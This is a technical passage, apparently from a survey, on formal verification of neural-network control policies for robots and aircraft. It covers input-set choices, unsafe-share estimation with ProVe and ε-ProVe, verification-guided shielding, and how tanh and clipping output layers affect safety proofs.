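A proof over the full range would cover every possible reading, but Corsi and colleagues obtained no such proof for any of the hundreds of policies they analysed. Even a complete proof would not cover what the sensors miss. In their other task, Mapless Navigation, the robot's seven laser beams are 30 degrees apart. At a distance of one metre, the gaps between beams are about half a metre wide, and the robot cannot detect an obstacle that lies within one.

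The boat's rule is an example of the second choice, a box around a danger that an expert describes. The 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues has similar rules for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot drives at constant speed and has 12 inputs (11 laser readings and the target's direction). It can turn left, turn right or go straight on. A proof for such a box holds in any building because the box is defined by sensor readings rather than locations. The proof does not cover an obstacle just beyond the "near" limit, or any danger the expert did not think of. The limits also assume that obstacles stand still.

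A third option is a small ball around one recorded state, which Marzari and colleagues' survey treats as the typical case. Verification is comparatively easy on a set this small. If the recorded state has an obstacle directly ahead, a proof shows that sensor noise within the ball cannot make the robot drive into it, but the proof does not apply outside the ball. If each reading may vary by 0.05 either way, covering the whole input range of the 12-input TurtleBot3 would take $10^{12}$ such sets.

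Engineers can also base safety properties on failures observed during training. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, recorded the states in which the robot acted unsafely during training, then defined a property by hand for the neighbourhood of each one. In their example, the robot must not turn left when three readings lie in the ranges 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.3 to 0.47 and four others lie between 0.9 and 1. These boxes concentrate on situations the robot has met, so they leave out dangers that never came up in training. If the policy was still changing when it failed, the recorded failures may also differ from those the final policy is prone to.

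### Readings that no room could produce

A box lets every input vary independently, but real readings depend on each other. Particle World's policy receives the agent's position as well as the four distances. Suppose that the arena is one unit wide, that all these inputs use the same unit, and that the agent is a point. At horizontal position $p$, there can be at most $p$ of free space on the left and $1 - p$ on the right. If $p$ and both distances range freely over $[0, 1]$, the fraction of combinations that could occur is at most

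$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac16.$$

The same holds vertically, so at most 1/36 of the box (under 3%) is possible in any arena of this size. The actual task uses five fixed layouts. In each one, the position determines all four distances, so without sensor noise the inputs that can occur have zero volume.

A proof over the box is still valid, since it covers all possible inputs as well as impossible ones. When the proof fails, though, the counterexample may be a set of readings that no room could produce. Extra constraints could remove some of these. The 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues notes that an input set can be any polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities, and "left distance at most $p$" is a linear inequality. Constraints between laser beams are harder to write, because next to a thin post one beam can be short and its neighbour long.

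Corsi and colleagues, following earlier work, typically counted a violation only if the wrong move won by a margin. For some $m > 0$, the forbidden set becomes

$$y_{\text{wrong}} \ge y_{\text{other}} + m \quad\text{for every other move}.$$

This rule removes inputs on which two scores are so close that a slight change in the readings could restore the right move. It does not remove all unphysical inputs, since an impossible set of readings can also produce a large gap between scores. It also weakens the proof. With $m = 0.1$, a policy that scores the wrong move at 0.52 and the right one at 0.50 counts as compliant, even though the robot makes the wrong move. For policies that only compare scores, $m$ has no fixed meaning, because multiplying every score by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any decision. The appendix that mentions the rule gives no value for $m$.

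Another response is to test the counterexamples. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) extended their verification procedure in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to list the inputs that violate the safety property, so that they could separately measure how often these inputs lead to collisions.

Some inputs violate a property whatever the policy does. In Mapless Navigation, the first property forbids

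$$x_3 - 0.17 < 0.015\,y_0,$$

where $x_3$ is the reading straight ahead and $y_0$ is the forward speed. If $x_3$ is below 0.155, the inequality holds for every speed from $-1$ to 1, so even a robot in full reverse breaks the rule. If the 0.17 allows for the robot's own size, which seems likely, many of these readings would put the obstacle inside the robot.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a share

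A counterexample in a small ball is useful because it shows that the policy fails close to a recorded state. A counterexample in a large box is much less informative, because almost every policy has one. For example, a verifier finds a counterexample for the two-input network with output $|d - v|$ on the unit square whether the limit is 0.9 or 0.1. With the limit at 0.9, the network violates the property only in two small corner triangles that make up 1% of the square, compared with 81% of the square when the limit is 0.1.

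The *unsafe share* distinguishes the two cases. It is the fraction of the input set's volume on which the policy gives a forbidden output:

$$\text{unsafe share} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}.$$

ProVe, the splitting tool from the 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues, computes the unsafe volume from interval bounds on the scores. A piece of the input set is safe if the forbidden move's highest possible score is below another move's lowest, and unsafe if the forbidden move's lowest possible score is above every other move's highest. ProVe keeps splitting the undecided pieces, then adds up the volumes of the unsafe pieces.

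The calculation for $|d - v|$ with a limit of 0.9 starts with a hundred squares of side 0.1. Interval bounds prove 98 of them safe and leave two undecided, at opposite corners, so the unsafe share lies between 0 and 2%. Quartering each undecided square gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two undecided ones, if we ignore single points on the edges. This narrows the range to 0.5–1.5%, and another round narrows it to 0.75–1.25%.

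Each round halves the uncertainty but doubles the number of undecided squares, which lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With more inputs, the number of undecided boxes grows much faster. For the TurtleBot3's 12 inputs, halving every side could multiply it by about $2^{11}$, or 2,048, per round. ProVe therefore stops at a minimum width $\varepsilon$, which Corsi and colleagues set to the lidar's precision. The result over-approximates the unsafe region, so the reported unsafe share tends to be too high.

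The pieces do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total on 15 aircraft properties, compared with 25,527 for the older verifier Neurify. However, Neurify was faster on four of the properties.

Policies that perform similarly in tests can differ in their unsafe share. Marchesini and colleagues trained their boat in three runs, using a method that reached a success rate of about 95%, and took the five most successful models from each run. On the rule for obstacles on the left, the average unsafe share was 9.3% for the first run, 5.3% for the second and 0.0% for the third. On a rule for obstacles on both sides, every run averaged at least 3.4%.

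An exact calculation has to find the boundary of the unsafe region. For a ReLU network, this region is a union of polytopes, and exact methods compute these polytopes and then their volumes. The problem is #P-hard, and Marzari and colleagues report in their survey that exact methods often produce so many fragments that they run out of memory.

### Estimating the unsafe region by sampling

Sampling avoids the overestimates that interval bounds give, but it underestimates the output range instead. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, ran a network on 20 random inputs and took the lowest and highest outputs as bounds. On one large input set, the true output range was about 0.0091 wide. Neurify's bound was 11 wide, over a thousand times too large. The sampled range was 0.0063 wide, missing almost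 a third of the true range. Sampled bounds are useful for comparing models, but they cannot prove that a property holds.

ε-ProVe, a later method from a group that includes all three of these researchers, samples individual regions of the input set. If no sample in a region violates the property, ε-ProVe classifies the region as safe. If one does, it either declares the whole region unsafe or splits it and samples again.

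If more than a fraction $\delta$ of a region is unsafe, the chance that $n$ independent uniform samples all miss the unsafe part is at most $(1 - \delta)^n$. For $\delta = 0.5\%$, 1,379 samples bring this below 0.1%. A test that passes a region when none of these samples is unsafe would therefore rarely pass a region that is more than 0.5% unsafe, but it could easily pass one with a smaller unsafe part. This error rate applies to each region separately. If ten thousand regions were each just over 0.5% unsafe, about ten would pass.

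Marzari and colleagues' survey compares ε-ProVe with two other approximate methods. PREMAP combines over- and under-approximations of the unsafe region, which it builds from linear bounds. RF-ProVe, another probabilistic method, combines bounds with sampling. The tasks are VCAS, the vertical collision avoidance network, and three simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and flying an aircraft into formation. Each table cell gives the percentage of the unsafe region that the method found, its approximation error and running time.

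| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%; 0%; 12.8 s | 90.48%; 0.02%; 0.65 s | 90.5%; 0.06%; 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%; 0%; 32.37 s | 76.47%; 0.27%; 2 s | 76.8%; 0.3%; 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%; 0%; 85.42 s | 76.51%; 0.5%; 12.2 s | 75.63%; 0.3%; 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%; 0%; 656.47 s | 85.02%; 0.3%; 260.23 s | 90.08%; 0.3%; 66 s |

An exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, and the table has no exact result for the other three tasks. Both probabilistic methods were faster than PREMAP on all four tasks, but neither was always faster than the other. The figures come from the group that developed ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, so an independent comparison would be useful.

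For safety, the coverage column matters more than the small errors. On CartPole and LunarLander, every method left about a quarter of the unsafe region off its list. A robot that followed its policy on every unlisted input would have no protection in that quarter. It is safer to list the regions that a verifier has proved safe and treat everything else as unsafe.

### Acting on the list while the robot runs

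Verification-guided shielding takes this safer approach. A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break the property. In Corsi and colleagues' Particle World tests, a shield that ran at every step prevented all collisions. It changed only 5 to 11% of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computation as they did without it.

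To call the shield less often, Corsi and colleagues used ε-ProVe to divide the input set into apparently safe and unsafe regions, which took four to eight minutes per policy. Marabou then checked the apparently safe regions and moved any that contained a counterexample to the unsafe list. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. The unsafe list had about 60,000 regions on average, too many to search quickly at every step, so a clustering program merged them into fewer, larger ones. Merging adds some safe inputs to the list, which causes unnecessary calls to the shield but does not reduce safety.

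With this list, the shield was active for 29 to 45% of decisions in Particle World, and computation fell to 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded policy. In Mapless Navigation, the shield was active for 1.3 to 61.7% of decisions, depending on the policy, and computation fell from about 4.5 times that of the unshielded policy to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the regions without a shield in that task have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee.

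A simpler scheme is to look up each input in the list of violating boxes and avoid the policy's decision if the input falls in one of them. For the boat, the search took less than 0.09 seconds, just fast enough for ten decisions a second. The search becomes too slow if the list is long. In the 2021 ProVe paper, it took 1.02 seconds for a robotic arm with an unsafe share of about 12%, while a movement step takes about 0.01 seconds.

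In 2025, Marzari and colleagues used the unsafe regions to build a control barrier function, a certificate that a program enforces by adjusting the commanded speeds as little as possible. On a real TurtleBot3, policies trained to avoid collisions reached the target in 72.7% of runs and collided in 24.9%. With the barrier, they reached the target in every run without colliding.

These averages come from only ten trajectories. A robot that collides in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row without a collision. The contribution of the enumerated regions is also unclear, because the barrier keeps the robot away from any obstacle its sensors detect, and the real-robot test compares the policy alone only with the policy plus the complete barrier. The published formula for the required clearance may contain a misprint, because it makes the clearance grow as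 the robot moves away from an unsafe region.

### Whether volume measures risk

The unsafe share treats all inputs in the box as equally likely, but a robot does not visit them equally often. Let $\rho$ be the probability density of the inputs that the robot meets within $X$, and let $U$ be the unsafe part of $X$. The chance that a decision in $X$ is a forbidden one is

$$P = \int_U \rho(x)\,dx,$$

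and this is sure to equal the unsafe share only if $\rho$ is uniform. If the density is nowhere more than $M$ times the uniform density, then $P$ is at most $M$ times the unsafe share. Without such an $M$, a small unsafe share puts no limit on $P$.

The ProVe paper and the boat paper both call the share an upper bound on the probability of failure, which is wrong in general. If $U$ fills 1% of the box but the robot makes 20% of its decisions there, then 20% of its decisions are forbidden, which exceeds the supposed bound of 1%. Corsi and colleagues had been more careful in their 2020 paper, noting that the rates are not the true probability of a violation because some states are more likely than others.

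In practice, the unsafe share of the input set may well overstate the risk. Corsi and colleagues plotted the states a CartPole policy visited over 10,000 episodes, and the violations were in states it rarely reached. Similarly, in Mapless Navigation, if the front reading can take any value from 0 to 1, at least 15.5% of the input set is unsafe for any policy with speeds between $-1$ and 1, yet one policy entered a listed region in only 1.3% of its decisions.

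Corsi and colleagues also tested whether the unsafe share ranks policies correctly. They chose six aircraft-avoidance networks with equally high rewards but different unsafe shares on two rules, "never turn towards an intruder that is close on the left" and the same rule for the right. They estimated collisions by comparing the networks' choices with the correct actions in a dataset of critical situations, without simulating any flights.

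| Unsafe share (approx.) | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated collisions | 14.21% | 9.34% | 8.22% | 5.04% | 3.71% | 0.72% |
| Collisions divided by share | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The ranking is perfect, but the last row varies by a factor of more than two, so these data can't be used to convert a share into a collision rate. A model that satisfied all 15 standard aircraft properties still had an estimated rate of 0.56%, close to the 0.72% of the best network in the table. Six networks on one task are also weak evidence for other robots.

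The unsafe share also depends on the box. If an engineer raises the "near" limit from 0.24 to 0.30 and the policy handles all the added inputs safely, the share falls, although the policy still fails on the same inputs. Shares are therefore comparable only between policies tested on the same box. Even then, a low share may just mean that the robot does very little. In the 2021 experiments, policies had low unsafe shares early in training, when the robots stayed still or circled near their starting point. Late in training, the share rose again while the success rate stayed high, because the robots had learned shorter and riskier paths.

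Weighting each unsafe region by how often the robot enters it would give an estimate of $P$, but only for the building where the robot recorded its visits. A region the robot has not yet entered would get no weight, however dangerous it is. Corsi and colleagues report that violations can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to find.

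## Output layers and squashing functions in continuous control

A policy that scores a few possible moves can output numbers of any size, because the robot only compares them. A policy that outputs a steering angle or motor torque must respect the actuator's limits, so its last step is usually a function that maps any real number into the allowed range. A safety property can then apply either to the *raw output*, the value of the last linear layer, or to the *applied action*, which the actuator receives. Some properties transfer between the two without loss, but for others, a proof about the raw output may not hold for the applied action.

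### Soft actor-critic policies

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a common algorithm for training such policies. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reward the policy both for doing its task and for acting as randomly as possible, which keeps it exploring. For each coordinate of the action, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The policy then draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from the standard normal distribution and computes

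$$u = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad a = \tanh(u).$$

The value $u$ can be any real number. The function tanh rises smoothly from $-1$ to 1, so $a$ always lies between these limits. A fixed rescaling then converts $a$ into physical units such as degrees of steering. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) apply tanh to each coordinate separately and use networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs.

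Randomness helps during training, but the finished policy often works better without it. Haarnoja and colleagues generally obtained a higher reward on a simulated four-legged robot by setting $\varepsilon$ to 0. The raw output is then the mean, $z = \mu(x)$, and the action is $\tanh(z)$. Everything before the tanh consists of linear layers and ReLUs.

### A threshold on one coordinate

Suppose a vehicle can steer up to 30 degrees either way, and a rule forbids steering more than 24 degrees to the left when an obstacle is near on that side. If $a = 1$ means 30 degrees to the left, the forbidden actions are those with $a > 0.8$. Because tanh is strictly increasing, this threshold has an exact counterpart at the raw output:

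$$a > 0.8 \iff z > \operatorname{atanh}(0.8) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1 + 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = \ln 3 \approx 1.0986.$$

A verifier that accepts only linear layers and ReLUs, as Reluplex did, can therefore drop the tanh and check whether $z$ ever exceeds 1.0986. Any proof or counterexample for the shortened network also holds for the full one. The same method works for lower limits and for any combination of limits joined by "and" and "or". For example, $|a| \le 0.8$ becomes $-1.0986 \le z \le 1.0986$.

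The threshold, $\ln 3$ (1.09861 to five decimals), should be rounded down. A threshold of 1.0986 is slightly stricter than necessary, but with 1.0987 a verifier could approve an action just above 0.8.

Thresholds close to the actuator's limit move a long way:

| Forbidden actions | Forbidden raw outputs | Raw units per unit of action at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | above 0.549 | 1.3 |
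| above 0.8 | above 1.099 | 2.8 |
| above 0.95 | above 1.832 | 10 |
| above 0.99 | above 2.647 | 50 |
| above 0.999 | above 3.800 | 500 |

Near the limit, large differences in the raw output barely change the action. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once the raw output passes about 9, so raw outputs of 10 and 50 are logged as the same action. Engineers therefore need the raw output to tell how close a policy is to choosing a noticeably different action.

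Every network that ends in tanh keeps the applied action between $-1$ and 1, even one with random weights, so proving this property gives no information about the policy. The same applies to "never full throttle" if full throttle means $a = 1$, because tanh never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic. A useful version needs a threshold below 1, such as 0.95.

A threshold at zero does not move, since $\tanh(z)$ and $z$ always have the same sign. Rules about direction, such as "speed up" or "slow down", are therefore the same at both layers. Aurora, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, has a single output that raises the sending rate when positive and lowers it when negative. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, used their tool whiRL to check rules about this sign. One such rule concerns whether the output can stay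 at or below zero indefinitely while delays are minimal and no data is being lost, which would mean the sender never speeds up despite good conditions.

### Bounding tanh instead of removing it

A verifier that supports tanh can check the network unchanged, but the extra layer may reduce precision. The network from the first section has inputs $d$ and $v$ between 0 and 1 and raw output $z = |d - v|$. With a tanh added, the output is $a = \tanh(z)$, and the rule is that $a$ must not exceed 0.8. The rule holds because the true maximum of $a$ is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.762$.

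At the raw output the proof is immediate. Linear relaxation showed earlier that $z \le 1$, which is below 1.0986.

At the applied action, the verifier also has to enclose tanh between two lines. Li and colleagues point out that the quality of such lines can depend on the range of values that reach the function. Here $z$ lies between 0 and 1, where tanh curves downwards, so every tangent lies above the curve and is a valid upper line. The tangent at the midpoint, $z = 0.5$, is

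$$\tanh(z) \le 0.462 + 0.786\,(z - 0.5),$$

which reaches 0.855 at $z = 1$. This is above 0.8, so the verifier can't decide. The tangent at $z = 1$ is

$$\tanh(z) \le 0.762 + 0.420\,(z - 1),$$

which never exceeds 0.762 on the interval and proves the rule. Any tangent that touches the curve at 0.68 or further right also works. A verifier with a fixed midpoint rule would have to split the input set to prove something that it could prove at once with a different line, or with no tanh.

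Interval arithmetic is exact at the tanh, because tanh is continuous and increasing and so maps the interval $[l, u]$ onto $[\tanh l, \tanh u]$. A threshold test before the tanh therefore gives the same answer as the corresponding test after it. In the example, the earlier interval bound of 2 on $z$ fails both tests, since 2 is above 1.0986 and $\tanh(2) = 0.964$ is above 0.8. If the verifier divides $d$ into equal strips, it needs eleven strips at either layer.

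Linear bounds are much looser when the raw output varies widely. For values from $-1$ to 5, a standard upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it further right. At $z = 5$ this line reaches about 4.1, although tanh never exceeds 1. A flat line at $\tanh(5)$ stays below 1 but is far too high at the left end of the interval. If the whole interval lies in the flat part of tanh, say from 3 to 5, almost any sensible bound is tight, because the action varies only from 0.995 to 0.9999.

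Lin (2025), in *Beyond Distributions*, reports that in about 40% of SAC training steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, actions clustered near the limits, where tanh is almost flat. The figure covers one task during training and comes from a paper that proposes an alternative to SAC. It may not carry over to a finished policy that uses its mean instead of sampling. But a policy that often pushes its actuators to the limit has large raw outputs, which may range from far below zero to far above it within a single input set. On such a set, the linear bounds on tanh would be loose. Checking a threshold on the raw output avoids this looseness, though the verifier still has to bound the rest of the network.

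### Rules that do not carry over

The exact transfer depends on treating one coordinate at a time. Suppose two motors share a power supply, and the rule is $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. Compare two pairs of raw outputs:

| Raw outputs | Raw sum | Applied actions | Applied sum | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.55) | 1.1 | (0.5005, 0.5005) | 1.001 | violated |
| (1.1, 0) | 1.1 | (0.8005, 0) | 0.8005 | satisfied |

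The raw sums are equal, so no threshold on $z_1 + z_2$ can separate the two cases. The boundary between allowed and forbidden raw outputs is a curve, which linear inequalities can only approximate.

A cautious linear rule still exists. For a given raw sum $s$ above zero, the applied sum is largest when both raw outputs equal $s/2$:

$$a_1 + a_2 = \frac{2 \sinh s}{\cosh s + \cosh(z_1 - z_2)} \;\le\; 2 \tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right).$$

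The right-hand side equals 1 at $s = \ln 3$, which is coincidentally the threshold from the steering example. If a verifier proves $z_1 + z_2 \le 1.0986$, the rule on the actions follows. If it finds a counterexample, an engineer has to apply tanh to the raw outputs to check whether the actions break the rule, because a pair such as (1.1, 0) exceeds the bound but still satisfies the rule.

If two action coordinates use the same tanh and the same scale, $a_1 \ge a_2$ holds exactly when $z_1 \ge z_2$. But a required margin, such as $a_1 \ge a_2 + 0.1$, does not correspond to any fixed margin between the raw outputs. Raw outputs of 0.2 and 0 give actions that differ by 0.197, while raw outputs of 3.2 and 3 give actions that differ by less than 0.002.

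A threshold that depends on the observation causes trouble even with a single action. The first rule for Mapless Navigation in the previous section forbids a forward speed $y_0$ with $x_3 - 0.17 < 0.015\,y_0$, where $x_3$ is the distance straight ahead. If the speed comes out of a tanh, the forbidden raw outputs are those with

$$z > \operatorname{atanh}\!\left(\frac{x_3 - 0.17}{0.015}\right)$$

whenever the fraction lies between $-1$ and 1. The inequality was linear in the distance and the speed, but it is no longer linear in the distance and the raw output. One remedy is to cut the range of $x_3$ into thin slices and to use the lowest threshold within each slice. This is sound but slightly too strict, and thinner slices reduce the excess.

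Some output layers don't allow a separate threshold for each raw output. Lin replaces the squashed Gaussian with a direction. The layer divides the network's raw vector $f$ by its length, mixes in random noise during exploration and scales the result to a fixed length $r$. The raw vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 5, 0) have the same first entry, but without noise they produce first actions of $0.71r$ and $0.20r$. A limit on the first action therefore involves every raw output, and with three or more coordinates the forbidden set of raw vectors is a round cone. This makes a simple steering limit harder to verify than it is with tanh.

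Softmax behaves in a similar way when a rule limits a probability. Suppose a policy samples one of its moves, and the probability of "forward" must not exceed 0.1. With only two moves, the forbidden set is exactly

$$y_0 - y_1 > \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.197,$$

a single linear inequality on the raw scores. With three moves, the probability is

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y_1 - y_0} + e^{\,y_2 - y_0}},$$

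and the boundary is curved. If left and right both lead forward by 1.5, the probability of going forward is 0.1004, just over the limit. If left leads by 3 and right ties with forward, it is 0.045, even though the two leads again add up to 3. As with the motors, there is a cautious linear test. The rule holds whenever the two leads add up to at least $2 \ln 4.5$, or about 3.008, though many harmless scores fail this test.

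Designers can also build a joint limit into the network instead of proving it. *ShardNet* (2026) takes this route, with an output layer that enforces the constraint. For the two motors, a very simple layer of this kind would subtract half of any excess from each action:

$$a_i' = a_i - \tfrac12 \,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1).$$

The actions (0.9, 0.5) sum to 1.4, which exceeds the power limit of 1, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from each to give (0.7, 0.3). The sum can never exceed 1, whatever the weights are. Like the limits of tanh, this guarantee comes from the layer and doesn't ensure that the policy chooses well. If the policy outputs (1, 1) to avoid an obstacle, the layer reduces the actions to (0.5, 0.5), and the vehicle may hit the obstacle while staying within the power limit.

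### When the policy samples its actions

A proof about the mean covers a SAC policy only if the deployed controller uses the mean. Suppose that for some observation the mean is 0.5 and the spread is 0.2. The deterministic action is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$, well below the limit of 0.8. If the controller samples, the action is forbidden whenever $u$ exceeds 1.0986, which is 2.99 spreads above the mean. The probability is

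$$P(a > 0.8) = P\!\left(\varepsilon > \frac{1.0986 - 0.5}{0.2}\right) \approx 0.0014.$$

This probability is small for one decision, but it adds up over a run. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, all with this mean and spread, the chance of at least one forbidden action within 100 seconds is about 75%.

A proof that the mean stays below the threshold generally guarantees only that the chance of a forbidden action is at most one half per decision, because half of all samples lie below the mean. A Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 before tanh squashing has a deterministic action of 0, in the middle of the range, but about 58% of its sampled actions are above 0.8 or below -0.8.

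No proof can establish "never above 0.8" for a sampled Gaussian, because its tail has no end. Two weaker statements are within reach, and both rest on the same inequality:

$$\mu(x) + k\,\sigma(x) \le 1.0986 \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

If the controller samples from the full Gaussian, the inequality limits the probability of a forbidden action at each decision. The limit is 0.00135 with $k = 3$ and about three in ten million with $k = 5$. Alternatively, the controller can discard any $\varepsilon$ outside $[-k, k]$ and draw again. The noise is then one more bounded input, and the inequality rules out forbidden actions entirely.

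The example narrowly fails the test with $k = 3$, because $0.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.1$. To pass with $k = 5$, the spread would have to be below 0.12. The verifier also needs an upper bound on the spread over the whole input set. Many implementations output the logarithm of the spread, which adds an exponential to the functions the verifier must enclose.

### Clipping as two ReLU layers

Clipping, called hard tanh when used as a network layer, is the main alternative to tanh. It leaves the raw output unchanged inside the allowed range and cuts it off at the limits. Thresholds inside the range therefore stay the same. With limits of $-1$ and 1, a clipped action exceeds 0.8 exactly when the raw output does. A clipped controller can violate "never full throttle", because every raw output of 1 or more gives full throttle. As with tanh, limits on a combination of actions do not carry over to the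 raw outputs. For example, the raw outputs (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) both sum to 3, but clipping turns the first into (1, 0), which satisfies $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, and the second into (1, 1), which violates it.

Unlike tanh, clipping consists of straight pieces, so a ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, adopt a construction that appends two ReLU layers to the policy. For limits of $-1$ and 1 it computes

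$$\mathrm{clip}(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z + 1)\bigr).$$

A raw output of 0.3 gives $1 - (2 - 1.3) = 0.3$. For a raw output of 4, the outer ReLU receives $-3$ and returns 0, so the result is 1. For a raw output of $-4$, the inner ReLU returns 0 and the result is $-1$.

The construction is exact for any single input, but Everett and colleagues warn that it can loosen the bounds over a set of inputs, since the verifier has to relax the two new ReLUs as well. They also advise using a flat lower line for both, so that no bound exceeds the actuator's limits. For example, suppose the raw output $z$ ranges from $-3$ to 3. With flat lower lines, the bounds on the action are $-1$ and 1 for every $z$, even though the true action at $z = -2$ is $-1$. If the outer ReLU instead gets a lower line of slope 1, the upper bound depends on $z$ again, but it rises to 3 at $z = 3$, which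 is three times the actuator's limit.

Clipping the bounding lines would keep more information, but Everett and colleagues avoid this because the clipped lines can make the optimisation problem non-convex, and a solver may then no longer find the true extremes efficiently. A verifier can also tighten the relaxation by splitting the policy's inputs into smaller regions. If the raw output over a region stays entirely below $-1$, between $-1$ and 1, or above 1, both added ReLUs are fixed and the relaxation is exact, but it may take many splits to confine the raw output to one of these ranges.

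*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) adds the same two layers without approximation. A hybrid zonotope is a set described by continuous variables, variables that can only be $-1$ or 1, and linear equations between them. The graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments, and one two-valued variable selects between them. Each ReLU adds one such variable, six continuous variables and five equations, so the description grows in proportion to the size of the network. A solver must still handle the $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs when it decides whether the set is empty.

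Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a system with a position, a speed and a command clipped to between $-1$ and 1. They worked backwards from an unsafe region to compute all the states that lead into it within five steps, then checked that none was a starting state. Computing these sets of states took 0.007 seconds and the checks took 0.56 seconds. Two methods based on linear relaxation could not rule out the system entering the unsafe region, although the system was safe.

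This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the other methods relax every ReLU in the policy, not only the two added for clipping. The policy also had only 15 hidden units. Together with the two clipping units, these require 85 binary variables over five steps. A SAC network with 512 hidden units and one clipped output would require 2,570 over the same five steps. A modern solver might be able to handle that many, but a result on 15 units is little evidence that it would do so quickly.

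### When the next state depends on the action

In a closed-loop property, the vehicle moves according to the applied action, so a verifier that drops the output function can produce a false proof. For example, a vehicle might travel at 10 metres per second and be able to brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. If the raw output is $-3$, the applied action is $\tanh(-3) \approx -0.995$, and the vehicle needs about 10 metres to stop. A model that used the raw output would have the vehicle brake at 15 metres per second squared and stop in 3.3 metres. A verifier could then prove that the vehicle stops before an obstacle 5 metres away, when the real vehicle would hit it.

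The motors' movements may differ even from the tanh's output. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, whose policy chooses a swing angle and an extension for each leg. Software converts these into target positions for the leg's two motors, and a conventional feedback controller drives the motors towards the targets. A threshold on the policy's output limits the swing angle or extension that the policy can choose. If a motor's target depends on both, a limit on that motor constrains the two actions jointly, with the difficulties described above. The motor's actual position also depends on how closely it follows the target, and describing that requires a model of the motor and its controller.

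Interval bounds stay exact when a threshold passes through tanh, but they can be very loose in a closed loop. They discard which state leads to which action, so the verifier has to allow every action in every state, as the VerticalCAS proof did within each cell. Everett and colleagues measured this looseness for a system whose state is a position and a speed, controlled by a policy with ten ReLUs. They divided the area of the computed reachable set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracted one, so zero means a perfect match.

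| Method | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy bounded first, then the motion | 654,556 | 0.023 s |
| Policy and motion bounded together, with lines | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| The same, with the starting set cut into 16 parts | 34 | 0.263 s |
| Together, with a more precise but costlier relaxation | 207 | 42.57 s |
| The same, with the starting set cut into 16 parts | 12 | 670.26 s |

Keeping the action as a linear function of the state reduced the error by a factor of about 400 and took no longer. The linear bounds on tanh therefore matter in a closed loop, although a threshold test does not need them. A loose bound at the output layer adds to the overestimation that accumulates from step to step.

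Verisig, a verifier by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), avoids drawing lines around tanh by treating it as a small physical process. For a fixed raw output $z$, let $w(t) = \tanh(tz)$. Then $w$ starts at 0 and follows the differential equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = z\,(1 - w^2),$$

and at $t = 1$ its value is exactly $\tanh(z)$. For $z = 1$, it rises from 0 to 0.762. If the raw output is uncertain, $z$ becomes an additional quantity that starts anywhere in its range and does not change.

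The right-hand side of the differential equation is a polynomial, which suits existing tools for bounding the motion of physical systems. Verisig rewrites every squashing function in the network as a differential equation of this kind and joins these equations to those of the vehicle. A single tool can then analyze the whole control loop, treating the network's calculation as a series of short phases during which the vehicle stands still. The rewriting is exact, but the tool still has to over-approximate the solutions of the differential equations. Each squashed unit adds an equation to every control step, so a large network takes a lot of computation to analyze even when the vehicle is simple. In a SAC policy with ReLUs in its hidden layers, only the output needs this rewriting, and the ReLUs have to be handled separately.

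## Deriving forbidden actions from forbidden states in a pursuit game

Most safety requirements for a vehicle concern its state, such as not touching the wall or not coming within 500 feet of another aircraft. To check a policy against such a requirement one decision at a time, an engineer has to work out which actions would eventually break it. This means looking more than one step ahead, because a state can satisfy the requirement and still leave no action that keeps it satisfied.

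### A vehicle and a wall

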